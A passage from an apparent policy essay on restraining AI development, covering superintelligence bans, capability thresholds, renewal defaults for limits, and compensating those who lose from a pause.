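Barnett and Callander both give reasons to act now, because they expect society to become more dependent on AI and the industry to become more powerful. If the timing claim is right, governments will find it easier to act while most of AI's value has yet to be realized. That is still the case for Anthropic's owners, since roughly 85 percent of the company's price at its share offering was growth value.

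Writing for Verfassungsblog in 2022, Maas listed features that had helped past restraint and that AI seemed to have weakly or not at all. They included a lack of profitable uses during development, public aversion, and a single institution in charge of the technology. AI now has far more profitable uses than it had then, and several competing companies still develop it. But public aversion has grown, at least towards data centres. The case for acting now therefore depends partly on whether voters who dislike data centres will also support limits on AI models.

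A narrower proposal would leave today's AI alone and prohibit capabilities that nobody yet has. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, along with many people from outside the field. The proposal has a clear political advantage because nobody would have to give up a product they already use.

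Restraint is difficult because companies may reach superintelligence by improving those same products. Governments could ban blinding lasers without touching range-finders because armies bought the two as separate devices. An AI company may train one model that writes better software, discovers better drugs and also comes closer to the prohibited level. If so, the limit has to stop some profitable products before anyone knows which would have reached that level. Shareholders who have paid for growth would resist, even though the realized value of superintelligence itself is zero.

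Others expect serious restraint only after visible harm. The UCLA Law Review article on technological risks similarly found that regulators tend to act late and then mostly catch up. The ozone hole and Fukushima support this view. Anthropic's pause in the summer also followed incidents rather than forecasts. The harm need not be a disaster. Higher electricity bills were enough to turn many voters against data centres, while warnings about losing control of AI had much less effect on how people voted.

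This is probably a good prediction of what governments will do, but it is a risky plan. The harm may be too large to reverse, or it may appear only after users and suppliers have come to depend on the technology. People may also respond to the last accident instead of the larger danger. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, a government might tighten computer security without restricting the training of more capable models.

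Critics think early limits will not work as intended or will only postpone the problem. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, disputes the idea behind Anthropic's proposal, that an AI improving its own software would become an all-powerful autonomous system. If the danger is imaginary, a pause would give up real benefits for nothing. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations takes the danger seriously but argues that the race can't slow down because the arms control Anthropic describes would be extremely complex.

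Local data-centre bans face a similar objection, since they may only move construction to places with dirtier electricity or weaker supervision. A temporary pause in training could also be followed by a sudden jump in capabilities if companies kept improving their chips in the meantime. Something like this happened with the land speed record, which barely rose between 1939 and the early 1960s, then shot up once drivers could get jet engines developed for aircraft.

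Such jumps seem to be uncommon, though. A long pause in AI would probably reduce demand for chips and drive some investors and researchers into other fields, so progress might resume more slowly than before. A delay can also be useful, as it was when biologists used part of theirs to find out whether recombinant DNA was dangerous. The objection is strongest against a pause that includes no plan to learn more about the technology.

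### Limits that bind later

A government can adopt a limit today that takes effect only when AI reaches a future threshold. Agreement should be easier because companies give up little at first and may not yet know which of them the limit will hurt most. The known weakness is that the limit takes effect just when companies are closest to the profit it would block. Anthropic, for example, had committed to pause, but it replaced that commitment when the relevant capabilities were near.

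Thresholds can also go out of date. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations now would need only about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, so a company could build it without reaching a threshold of 10^26. Regulators could lower the threshold regularly or base the limit on tests of what a model can do. But a company has reason to dispute a test that would cost it billions, so an outside body should judge the result. A limit set by statute would at least be harder to remove than one set by executive order.

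Renewal dates make a limit easier to accept, since its opponents can hope that it will expire. They also force governments to look at new evidence. Their weakness is that opponents have only to block renewal, as France did with the ban on bombing from balloons. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each support a limit with probability 0.7, independently of one another. If all three must agree to renew it, it survives with probability

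0.7³ ≈ 0.34.

If it stays in force unless all three agree to repeal it, it survives with probability

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97.

The real difference would be smaller, because parties often control more than one of the three and Congress can sometimes override a veto. But the default still matters. The ban on mining in Antarctica and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill both favour restraint by default. The bill would end its moratorium only when Congress had passed a law to protect the public. Such a limit may outlast its purpose, as the American ban on supersonic flight arguably did. The bill's condition is also vague enough for a future Congress to satisfy it with a law that does very little. A sensible compromise might be to require a public review every few years but keep the limit in force unless the government votes to change it.

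Governments have also compensated the people who lose from restraint. Congress paid companies that had invested in the supersonic airliner, and Germany paid the owners of its reactors. AI's expected profits are too large for most governments to compensate in full. A one-year delay for every company would cost Anthropic's shareholders alone about $116 billion at the offering price, dozens of times what Germany paid. Compensation based on share prices would also pay investors for exaggerated hopes, and companies might build faster if they expected the government to pay them for stopping.

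It would be much cheaper to compensate workers, suppliers with cancelled contracts, and towns that had built roads and power lines for a data centre. They have spent money or made plans, and they can show what they lost. Owners could receive less, since they accepted a risk for a chance of large profits. While the limit lasted, owners would also keep the income from existing models and save the cost of training new ones.

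Companies can also use compensation to overcome restraint. In October Trump suggested that they pay communities or residents a "dividend" for accepting data centres. Paying 20,000 residents $1,000 each would cost a company $20 million a year, a small sum for a project that costs billions. Some of the towns that voted against data centres might accept such an offer, because they were objecting to problems that money can make up for. But people who fear losing control of advanced AI would have no reason to change their minds.
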